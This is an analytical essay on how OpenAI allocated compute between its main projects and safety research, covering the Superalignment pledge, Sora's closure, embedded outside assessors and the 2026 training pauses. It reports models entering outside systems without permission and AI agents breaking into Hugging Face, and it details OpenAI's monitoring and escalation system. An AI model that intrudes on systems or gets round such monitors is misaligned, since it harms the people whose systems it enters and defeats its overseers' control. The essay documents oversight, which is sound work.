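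An executive who controls computing credits can end a project without cancelling it, by giving it too few. If an idea needs 1,000 chips for two weeks to show whether it works at scale, a team with 100 chips needs 20 weeks for the same run, and by then colleagues have probably released a better language model for it to beat. One former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but that people doing it always felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

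Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research uses most of OpenAI's compute, and he pointed to hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves and that went beyond any single product. He argued that releasing models to real users improves the science because researchers learn sooner what fails. He also said he had never been more confident in OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher, an AI system that does AI research.

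There are good arguments for Chen's side. He sees the whole budget, while each applicant sees only what happened to a few requests, and people whose requests failed are more likely to talk to a reporter. His claim is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that R&D took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Work on language models can also be long-term research, since OpenAI spent years on reasoning before it had a product. And if an automated researcher works, OpenAI could use it to pursue the neglected ideas. But Chen also helps decide who gets compute, and he was answering criticism when OpenAI needed investors.

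Both accounts can be accurate, because the employees complained about how OpenAI divided its research compute, while Chen's figure is about the total. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for long-term research. If 56 of those go to language models and 300 small projects share the other 4, Chen's statement is true, but the average small project gets 1/75 of a unit.

### Tworek and continual learning

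Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and helped create o1, its first reasoning model. He resigned as a vice-president of research in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning. A language model's internal numbers are fixed once training ends. It can use what a customer tells it during a task only while that text fits in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A model with continual learning would keep updating its internal numbers from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Others who knew of the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach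 and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. OpenAI sided with Pachocki, according to a WIRED report summarised in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

Pachocki's judgement was reasonable given what people knew then. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, sets out the case that continual learning may be unnecessary. New employees often take six months to become useful, but if a context window could hold everything a worker sees in that time, the model would not need to change its internal numbers. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that more of the same training will be enough. Reinforcement learning works best where a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a task. Developers can do this with a piece of software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents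 sent through its checkout.

Tworek had earlier benefited from the same kind of decision that went against him here. According to 许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, a Chinese account of an interview with him, he credits the o-series reasoning models partly to leaders, including Pachocki, who gave the project a large share of compute at the decisive moment. He complains that the next unproven idea did not get the same chance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he also blames rigid team boundaries and pay so high that researchers avoid risking their jobs. He thinks all the large developers are refining the same Transformer design and making products that most users can't tell apart.

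Tworek had a start-up to promote by the time he gave some of these interviews. He founded Core Automation, which aims to build models that learn while in use. The title of his interview with Krawiec, *Polak rzucił pracę w OpenAI i stworzył biznes wart 4 mld dolarów*, put its value at $4 billion. Axios (2026) reported that by August it was seeking up to $500 million and had hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Another start-up, Adaption Labs, is working on models that keep learning, according to Fortune (2026).

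OpenAI's narrower focus therefore added a competitor, and the idea survived outside the company, though on a much smaller budget. At its 2025 rate of R&D spending, OpenAI would have used up $500 million in under ten days. Tworek thinks coding agents make a small budget less of a handicap because they make it easy to write the code for an unfamiliar design, and he hopes to shorten some experiments from a month to a day. Easier coding will not help much if a new design's advantages appear only in large models.

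### Users in distress

Some people, including teenagers, have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and several families have sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day programme that OpenAI announced on September 2, 2025. OpenAI would add protections for teenagers and send conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently. More than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise the company.

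In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped the company train ChatGPT's default model, and that responses falling short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted had dropped by 65 to 80%. OpenAI both defined that behaviour and measured the result. A drop of that size also leaves 20 to 35% of the failures. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand had a sensitive conversation in a given week, that would be 800,000 people, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

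The 120-day safety programme ran to the end of December, so the code red fell in its last month. It is unclear whether the code red helped or hurt the safety work. That work concerned ChatGPT itself, so it might have benefited from extra engineers, or managers might have put speed and popularity first.

Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy team and led its research on emotionally dependent users, left in January for Anthropic's alignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she had worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

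Jenny Xiao, a partner at Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same report that OpenAI's strongest advantage was no longer its research but its users' behaviour, which she called much "stickier". This may help explain why Vallone's job was so hard. Habitual use is good for OpenAI's revenue, and for a small minority of users it is the problem Vallone was supposed to solve. Neither Xiao nor the people who spoke about Vallone made that connection, but a company that puts most of its effort into one chatbot's popularity probably becomes less willing to discourage people from using it.

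When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, he suggested that its economic research was becoming less impartial and more promotional. Such departures are also a loss to the public, because much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's effects comes from research that OpenAI chooses to publish.

On March 24, 2026, Altman handed responsibility for safety to Chen and for security to Greg Brockman so that he could focus on raising money and securing data centres. Heath (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that safety moved inside Chen's research organisation. OpenAI had already dissolved two safety teams in 2024, NBC Los Angeles reported in *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. Under Chen, safety researchers work close to the people who train the models, which may help them catch problems early. But Chen also has to deliver those models,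 and a safety researcher who wants to delay one now has to persuade him or appeal to someone above him.

### The end of "side quests"

In mid-March, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. Altman and Chen were reviewing what to cut.

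In 2025 OpenAI released the Sora app, a web browser called Atlas and shopping features for ChatGPT, and announced a hardware device with the designer Jony Ive. Altman compared this to betting on a series of start-ups. That resembles Nelson's advice to run several approaches at once, but Nelson assumed each approach would have enough money to be tested fairly. Current and former employees said that OpenAI often moved compute between teams at short notice and that the strategy was hard to follow. An "agent mode" that could use a web browser reportedly lost most of its users because they did not know what it was for.

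Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". Tangermann reports in *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* that she told staff the company was acting as if it were under a code red, but doubted that declaring codes for everything made much sense.

OpenAI seems to have focused on the wrong rival in December. Altman responded to Google's Gemini 3 by improving ChatGPT and pausing work on some agents. Anthropic's Claude models were already making progress in coding by then, and within four months coding agents were OpenAI's priority. Google had made a similar mistake in 2025, when it neglected coding while trying to beat OpenAI at chat.

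Anthropic is the strongest example in favor of concentration in this period. It has stayed out of audio, image and video generation, and Tworek praised it for doing more with less compute and a smaller team. But it also picked the right thing to concentrate on. A developer that had put everything into video in 2024 would have been just as focused, and that choice would now look like a mistake.

### Sora

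OpenAI announced on March 24 that it would close Sora. It had previewed the model in February 2024 and released the app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000.

The best-known figure for Sora's cost comes from one unnamed person, who told The Wall Street Journal that it was "losing roughly a million dollars a day", as quoted by Kotaku. Sacra's *OpenAI reallocates GPUs to coding and enterprise* gives a much higher estimate, about $15 million a day. Sacra also estimates that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of one chip's time. At $2 per chip-hour, a clip would cost about $1.33, so $15 million would pay for some 11 million clips a day, or 11 for each user even at the app's peak.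 But app users could make only about five free clips a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A million dollars would pay for about 750,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users. The lower figure is much more plausible, at least for Sora's last months.

The million dollars a day that Sora reportedly used would rent about 21,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each. That is $365 million a year, or around 5% of what OpenAI spent on providing its products in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* reports that OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, which presumably freed more chips. The savings helped OpenAI, which was short of chips, but were too small to change its position against Anthropic by themselves.

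Heath attributes Sora's closure mainly to chips, since those used for making videos were unavailable for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman giving a similar reason, that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute and product capacity on "automated researchers and companies". Closing the app cut costs, but it also removed a legal risk as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, because the app had drawn complaints over unauthorised videos of public figures.

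The decision to close Sora looks sudden from outside. Seven weeks earlier Simo had said she was excited about it, and OpenAI updated the app's content policies the day before it announced the closure. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before either company paid the other.

### Science and robotics

On April 17 Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, announced that they were leaving. OpenAI split the science group among its other research teams and moved Prism, the group's tool for researchers, into the Codex team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. Peebles argued in his farewell that research like Sora needs insulation from a company's main products (Quartz, 2026). Sora had some organisational insulation because its team sat in the research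 department, but it shared a limited supply of chips with OpenAI's other teams.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in November 2026, the second time it had closed one. The first was in October 2020, when it stopped work on a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, explained in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021) that learning methods worked extremely well where data was plentiful, but robotics had too little. OpenAI then put more of its effort into language models, which led to ChatGPT two years later.

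OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and tried to solve the data problem by producing its own training data. By January 2026, about 100 people were working in three daily shifts at a San Francisco laboratory to record this data, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). Altman was publicly recruiting for the team at the end of May (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*), and in September OpenAI was still offering base salaries of up to $500,000.

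On November 13, OpenAI confirmed that it no longer had a separate robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers moved to Chen's main research group, and the hardware and applied staff to Brockman's product organisation. OpenAI said this would speed up robotics. In March, it had given robotics as the reason for keeping Sora's research team. In November, a spokesperson said that researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on video models such as Sora, but had since found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly.

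The main public evidence for the new route is an Nvidia test in which Astra, with no extra training on robot data, controlled simulated robots that handled objects (unwire.hk, *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%*, 2026).

| Model and method | Tasks completed | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, working through a long coding-agent session | 74.8% | about $36.40 per successful task |
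| GPT-6 Astra, giving commands directly | 66.3% | about $1.96 per successful task, 18.6 seconds per decision |
| Best specialist model on the public leaderboard | 51.0% | not run by Nvidia in the same test |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a specialist model | 36.8% | decides in milliseconds |
| π0.5, a specialist model | 28.0% | decides in milliseconds |

Astra beat every specialist model by a wide margin, although its makers had not built it for the task. Its best-performing method had a success rate 8.5 percentage points higher than its cheaper one, but cost nearly 19 times as much per success. A robot that takes 18 seconds per decision can't catch a slipping object. Guanya Shi, who researches robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that he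 still expects robots to need small models on their own computers, because large models run on distant servers that a robot can't reach when its connection fails.

Protein design, which is usually done with specialised biology models, is a similarly mixed case. OpenAI reported in November that its general GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

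On this evidence, general models have replaced the expensive part of the separate teams' work, since OpenAI no longer needs to collect as much robot data before it can start on robotics. The fast control of real machines still needs specialists. OpenAI kept its robotics staff and still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027, so it can return to robotics more easily than it could after 2020. Returning to video generation would be harder, because OpenAI cancelled its future video models and the man who led the work has left.

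### Results so far

The code red did not quickly restore OpenAI's lead. Two months later, a former employee told the Financial Times that Google and Anthropic had "consensus stronger models". OpenAI was ahead of Google by the summer, mostly because of later models. Altman told staff on March 24 that OpenAI had finished the first stage of training a model codenamed Spud, so that run must have begun before Simo's speech about side quests. The speech could affect how OpenAI finished and sold Spud, but OpenAI had already decided to build it.

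OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 50%, according to the Russian trade site Sostav. The increase is probably from the previous quarter, because OpenAI took in only $13.1 billion in all of 2025. That would put its second-quarter revenue at about $6.7 billion and its first-half revenue at no more than about $13.3 billion, unless sales fell between the first and second quarters. Anthropic, which OpenAI was chasing, took in $16.29 billion in the same six months, so it had probably overtaken OpenAI in sales, though the two may count sales through cloud companies differently. OpenAI also reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing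 rapidly.

These figures can't isolate the effect of refocusing. Demand for coding agents was rising for every developer, and OpenAI might have grown as fast with Sora still running. The refocusing did give more of OpenAI's chips to products that businesses pay for, and 50% growth in a quarter is consistent with that having worked.

Google also turned to coding and had caught up by November. Three of the largest developers were then competing hardest over the same kind of product, built on the same kind of model. The competition gave customers better coding tools but left the developers little room to slow down. The former employee who thought OpenAI's models were weaker also said that OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because rivals could pull ahead. Six months later, OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training.

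## OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

In July 2023, more than two years before its code red over ChatGPT, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to safety research. A reserve like this should protect safety work when the main project needs the same chips. OpenAI set up a team for the work, but according to people who knew the team, it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

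### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead its new Superalignment team. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. The team was to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction. OpenAI set the team a deadline of four years.

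OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Before that, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge. It also needed ways to check the result, such as deliberately training misbehaving models to see whether its tests caught them.

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The words "secured to date" limited the promise to compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, so chips it bought later did not count, though a South China Morning Post headline presented the pledge as a fifth of everything OpenAI had. The compute did not all have to go to the new team, since OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". OpenAI described the work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safe, so the 20%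 presumably did not include tests and filters for current products.

OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the amount, according to one of Kahn's sources. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year. If safety research continued to get 20 units, its share of the total after t years would be 20% ÷ 3ᵗ.

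| July | OpenAI's total compute | Share if safety research has 20 units | Share if it has 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2027 | 8,100 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

Over the four years, 20 units would come to about 1.1% of all the compute OpenAI had, and 5 units to less than 0.3%. A fifth would have been about 18 times as much as 20 units. The tripling is an assumption, but even if capacity only doubled each year, 20 units would shrink to 1.25% of the total by 2027.

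OpenAI had a reasonable motive to promise a fixed amount, because it could not know in 2023 how many chips it would buy later. Starting small also suited the plan, which needed most of its compute once the automated researcher existed. But if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could have shown before 2027 that it had broken the promise.

### Refused requests

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The team got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its "flex" requests for extra compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

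The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that means a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, it can be compared with the example above, where capacity would have averaged about 164 units over the team's ten months. Twenty units would have been about 12% of that, and five units about 3%. A share of 1 to 2% is below both and fits only a plan that left most of the compute for the end. Older chips also do less work per hour, so the team's share of the actual computation may have been even lower.

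Some of the refusals have an innocent explanation, since every research team asks for more compute than there is. The team had only about 25 people by the end. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and 1 to 2% of that would be $50 million to $100 million, or $2 million to $4 million a person. A fifth would have been $40 million a person, which so small a group probably could not have spent well. The team did publish its experiments on weak models controlling stronger ones, but one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of chips had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The team therefore seems to have been well below the point where more compute would have been wasted.

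The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. The team thus lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. Another source said there had been a shortage from the start. In both accounts, the team had to bargain for its compute, which a reserve should have made unnecessary.

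All of these people spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances. They were also taking a risk, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. While the clause was in force, though, unhappy employees could not speak freely, so the lack of complaints before May 2024 is poor evidence that the team had what it needed.

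### The team's end

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". He urged the colleagues who stayed to change the company's culture, according to Goldman (2024). OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

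Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They wanted to put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about future ones. They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

That August, Altman reaffirmed the 20% pledge in different words. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports it as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety measures. Taken literally, this was a larger promise, because it would grow with OpenAI's total compute. In the example above, it would have come to 60 units in July 2024 rather than 20. It was also much looser, since "safety measures" could include the testing and filtering that any commercial chatbot needs. OpenAI could meet it without giving any more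 compute to the problem that the Superalignment team had worked on.

More safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) listed eight departures by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously OpenAI's argument for moving safety researchers into its main research division, but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. A separate team with old chips can't test its methods on the newest models, but researchers who work beside the people training those models might be able to. No public figures show whether the reassigned staff got more compute after the move.

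OpenAI dissolved a second group, AGI Readiness, later in 2024. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed a third group, Mission Alignment. Despite its name, that team seems to have done little or no alignment research. Altman had announced it in September 2024 as a team to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and a TechCrunch article quoted on Ftrain described its job as explaining that mission to the public and to employees. OpenAI moved its seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The closure is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI treats safety research, and it probably took no chips away from that research.

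The handover of safety to Mark Chen in March 2026 matters more. In 2023 the chief scientist, who also sat on the board, co-led the safety team. Chen can give safety researchers all the chips they need or refuse their requests, and OpenAI no longer has a separate team whose leaders might publicly resign if he refused.

### What outsiders can count

OpenAI published no figure against which either version of the promise could be checked. Some people have instead tried to estimate safety's share of a company's research by sorting the titles of its papers and blog posts into safety and everything else. In one such count, which covered publications up to 2025, safety fell as a share of Anthropic's output and rose as a share of OpenAI's, contrary to both companies' reputations.

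The method has serious flaws. Anthropic posts many safety results on a separate website, so a count based only on its main research page misses them. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, which makes safety look like a small part of its work. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

The worst problem with using publications to measure safety effort is that companies publish safety research more readily than research that would help their rivals. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety. In one year, the safety researchers publish 40 papers and the others publish 60, so safety makes up 40% of publications. The next year, the company becomes more secretive, and the safety researchers publish 40 papers again while the others publish only 20. Safety's share of publications rises to 67%, although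 safety researchers are still 10% of the total.

OpenAI also answered a questionnaire for a safety scorecard by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group. It reported that government institutes and independent laboratories had tested early versions of its o3 model. This tells us who tested a finished or nearly finished model, but not how much research went into making the model safe.

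Laws have so far measured the compute used to train a model, not the share a company devotes to safety research. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

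Both limits are based on the total compute used for one model. They are easy to apply because a developer can estimate that total before training starts. However, they don't cover most experiments, and final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. A developer could run 100 experiments of 5 × 10²⁴ operations each, using five times the Californian limit in total, without any single experiment reaching even the European limit. If a company closed its safety teams and gave their chips to the main project's experiments, the compute counted for its next model might not change either.

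### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators can learn more than any of these methods reveal if a company gives them access. Until recently, companies gave them little. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement (METR 2026). OpenAI provided the model and its unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

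In October Anthropic went much further and gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. They received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may talk with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

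Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval first.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish and was chosen by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to share with the public. If compute is subject to redaction, METR might not be able to publish how many chips the safety teams get, even if it finds out.

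Altman had promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-like access too. On November 16 OpenAI described pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers have, depending on the pilot, such as partly trained models, source code and monitoring records.

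| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to |
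| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research something important in an interview, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but the public would not learn what the employee said.

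Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx argued that such conversations help outsiders find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

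In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the pilots valuable and the partners credible. But he noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main purpose. He also quoted three safety researchers who see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired them over their handling of sensitive information, a reason they dispute. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised more.

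Some terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI are better than they first look. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A public refusal harms a company more than a private one, like those the Superalignment team received in 2023.

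### One project to inspect

The clearest argument for concentration comes from METR's assignment. A few researchers can study one very large reinforcement-learning run closely, but if OpenAI divided the same compute among twenty smaller runs, METR would have to pick a few and guess about the rest. OpenAI's own safety researchers benefit similarly, since a test or monitor they build for the main model protects most of what customers use.

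One project can still produce far more material than people can read. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit later spent six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so many records that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Having only one company to examine did not make up for the investigators' lack of time and reliable tools.

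Concentration also gives the executives who want the main project finished control over safety researchers' chips, promotions and access to training records. If those executives refuse a researcher's request, there may be nobody else below the chief executive to ask.

A single project probably helps inspectors only if their access does not depend on its managers. METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to that than any of the pilots at OpenAI, though Anthropic granted them voluntarily. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation's board is above the company's managers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's structure, says safety and security decisions are the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept full control after the company's restructuring. Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee, which will also receive its unredacted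 findings. The committee could ask every quarter how many chips the safety researchers requested and how many they got. None of the four assessors' published assignments includes that question.

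## The training pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Each company then halted part of its model training for some weeks. These halts are the closest thing so far to a test of whether one developer can slow its main project while its rivals keep going.

Nearly all the details of the pauses come from the two companies. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought they were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

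### What OpenAI halted

OpenAI slowed down in stages. At a security conference in early August, a member of its technical staff said it had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. On August 7 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level is defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules it first published in 2023 for handling dangerous capabilities. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter security standard.

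*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold. OpenAI wrote that rule when such models were still hypothetical and a pause meant giving up nothing. It was rewriting the framework by mid-August, so the next version may not contain the same commitment.

OpenAI announced the largest step on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement-learning runs for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while its engineers strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was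 moving safety and alignment work first, whereas in 2023 its safety team had waited in the same queue for chips as everyone else.

OpenAI kept smaller training runs, other research and customer products going during its pause. It did not publish what share of its chips the pause affected, and the share may have been modest, because experiments use most of a developer's R&D compute. Microsoft's halt in 2002 lasted four times as long as OpenAI's pause and stopped an entire division.

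Safety was probably not the only motive for OpenAI's pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If he is right, competition for scarce staff can slow a developer down, whereas in the race models, competition almost entirely speeds developers up.

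### The cost of monitoring

The August 18 measures included a monitoring system that OpenAI meant to keep after the pause. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it generates. They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity, and they should not have to persuade an executive first.

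OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement-learning runs and tests in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between jobs. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because a model has to attempt each task before the attempt can be scored.

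The overhead affects a developer more if it has concentrated its chips on one large run. Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute and uses three-quarters of the compute in its main reinforcement-learning run for inference.

| Main run | Inference to monitor | Cost of monitoring | Cut to other projects if they pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 15 units | 3 units | under 4% |
| 80 units | 60 units | 12 units | 60% |

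A developer whose main training run is small can free up compute for monitoring by trimming its other projects slightly, but one with a large main run must either cut its few remaining projects deeply or take the compute from the main run. Taking it from the main run means the run needs 15% more chip time, so a run planned for 12 weeks takes nearly 14. Every such run would be delayed by about as long as the August pause lasted. Refocusing on one project also brings more of a developer's compute under the monitoring requirement, which covers runs on the strongest models but exempts experiments on weaker ones.

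One large run saves money on designing monitors, since engineers need to adapt them to fewer environments. But the cost of running the monitors grows with the amount of compute monitored, however few projects the developer has.

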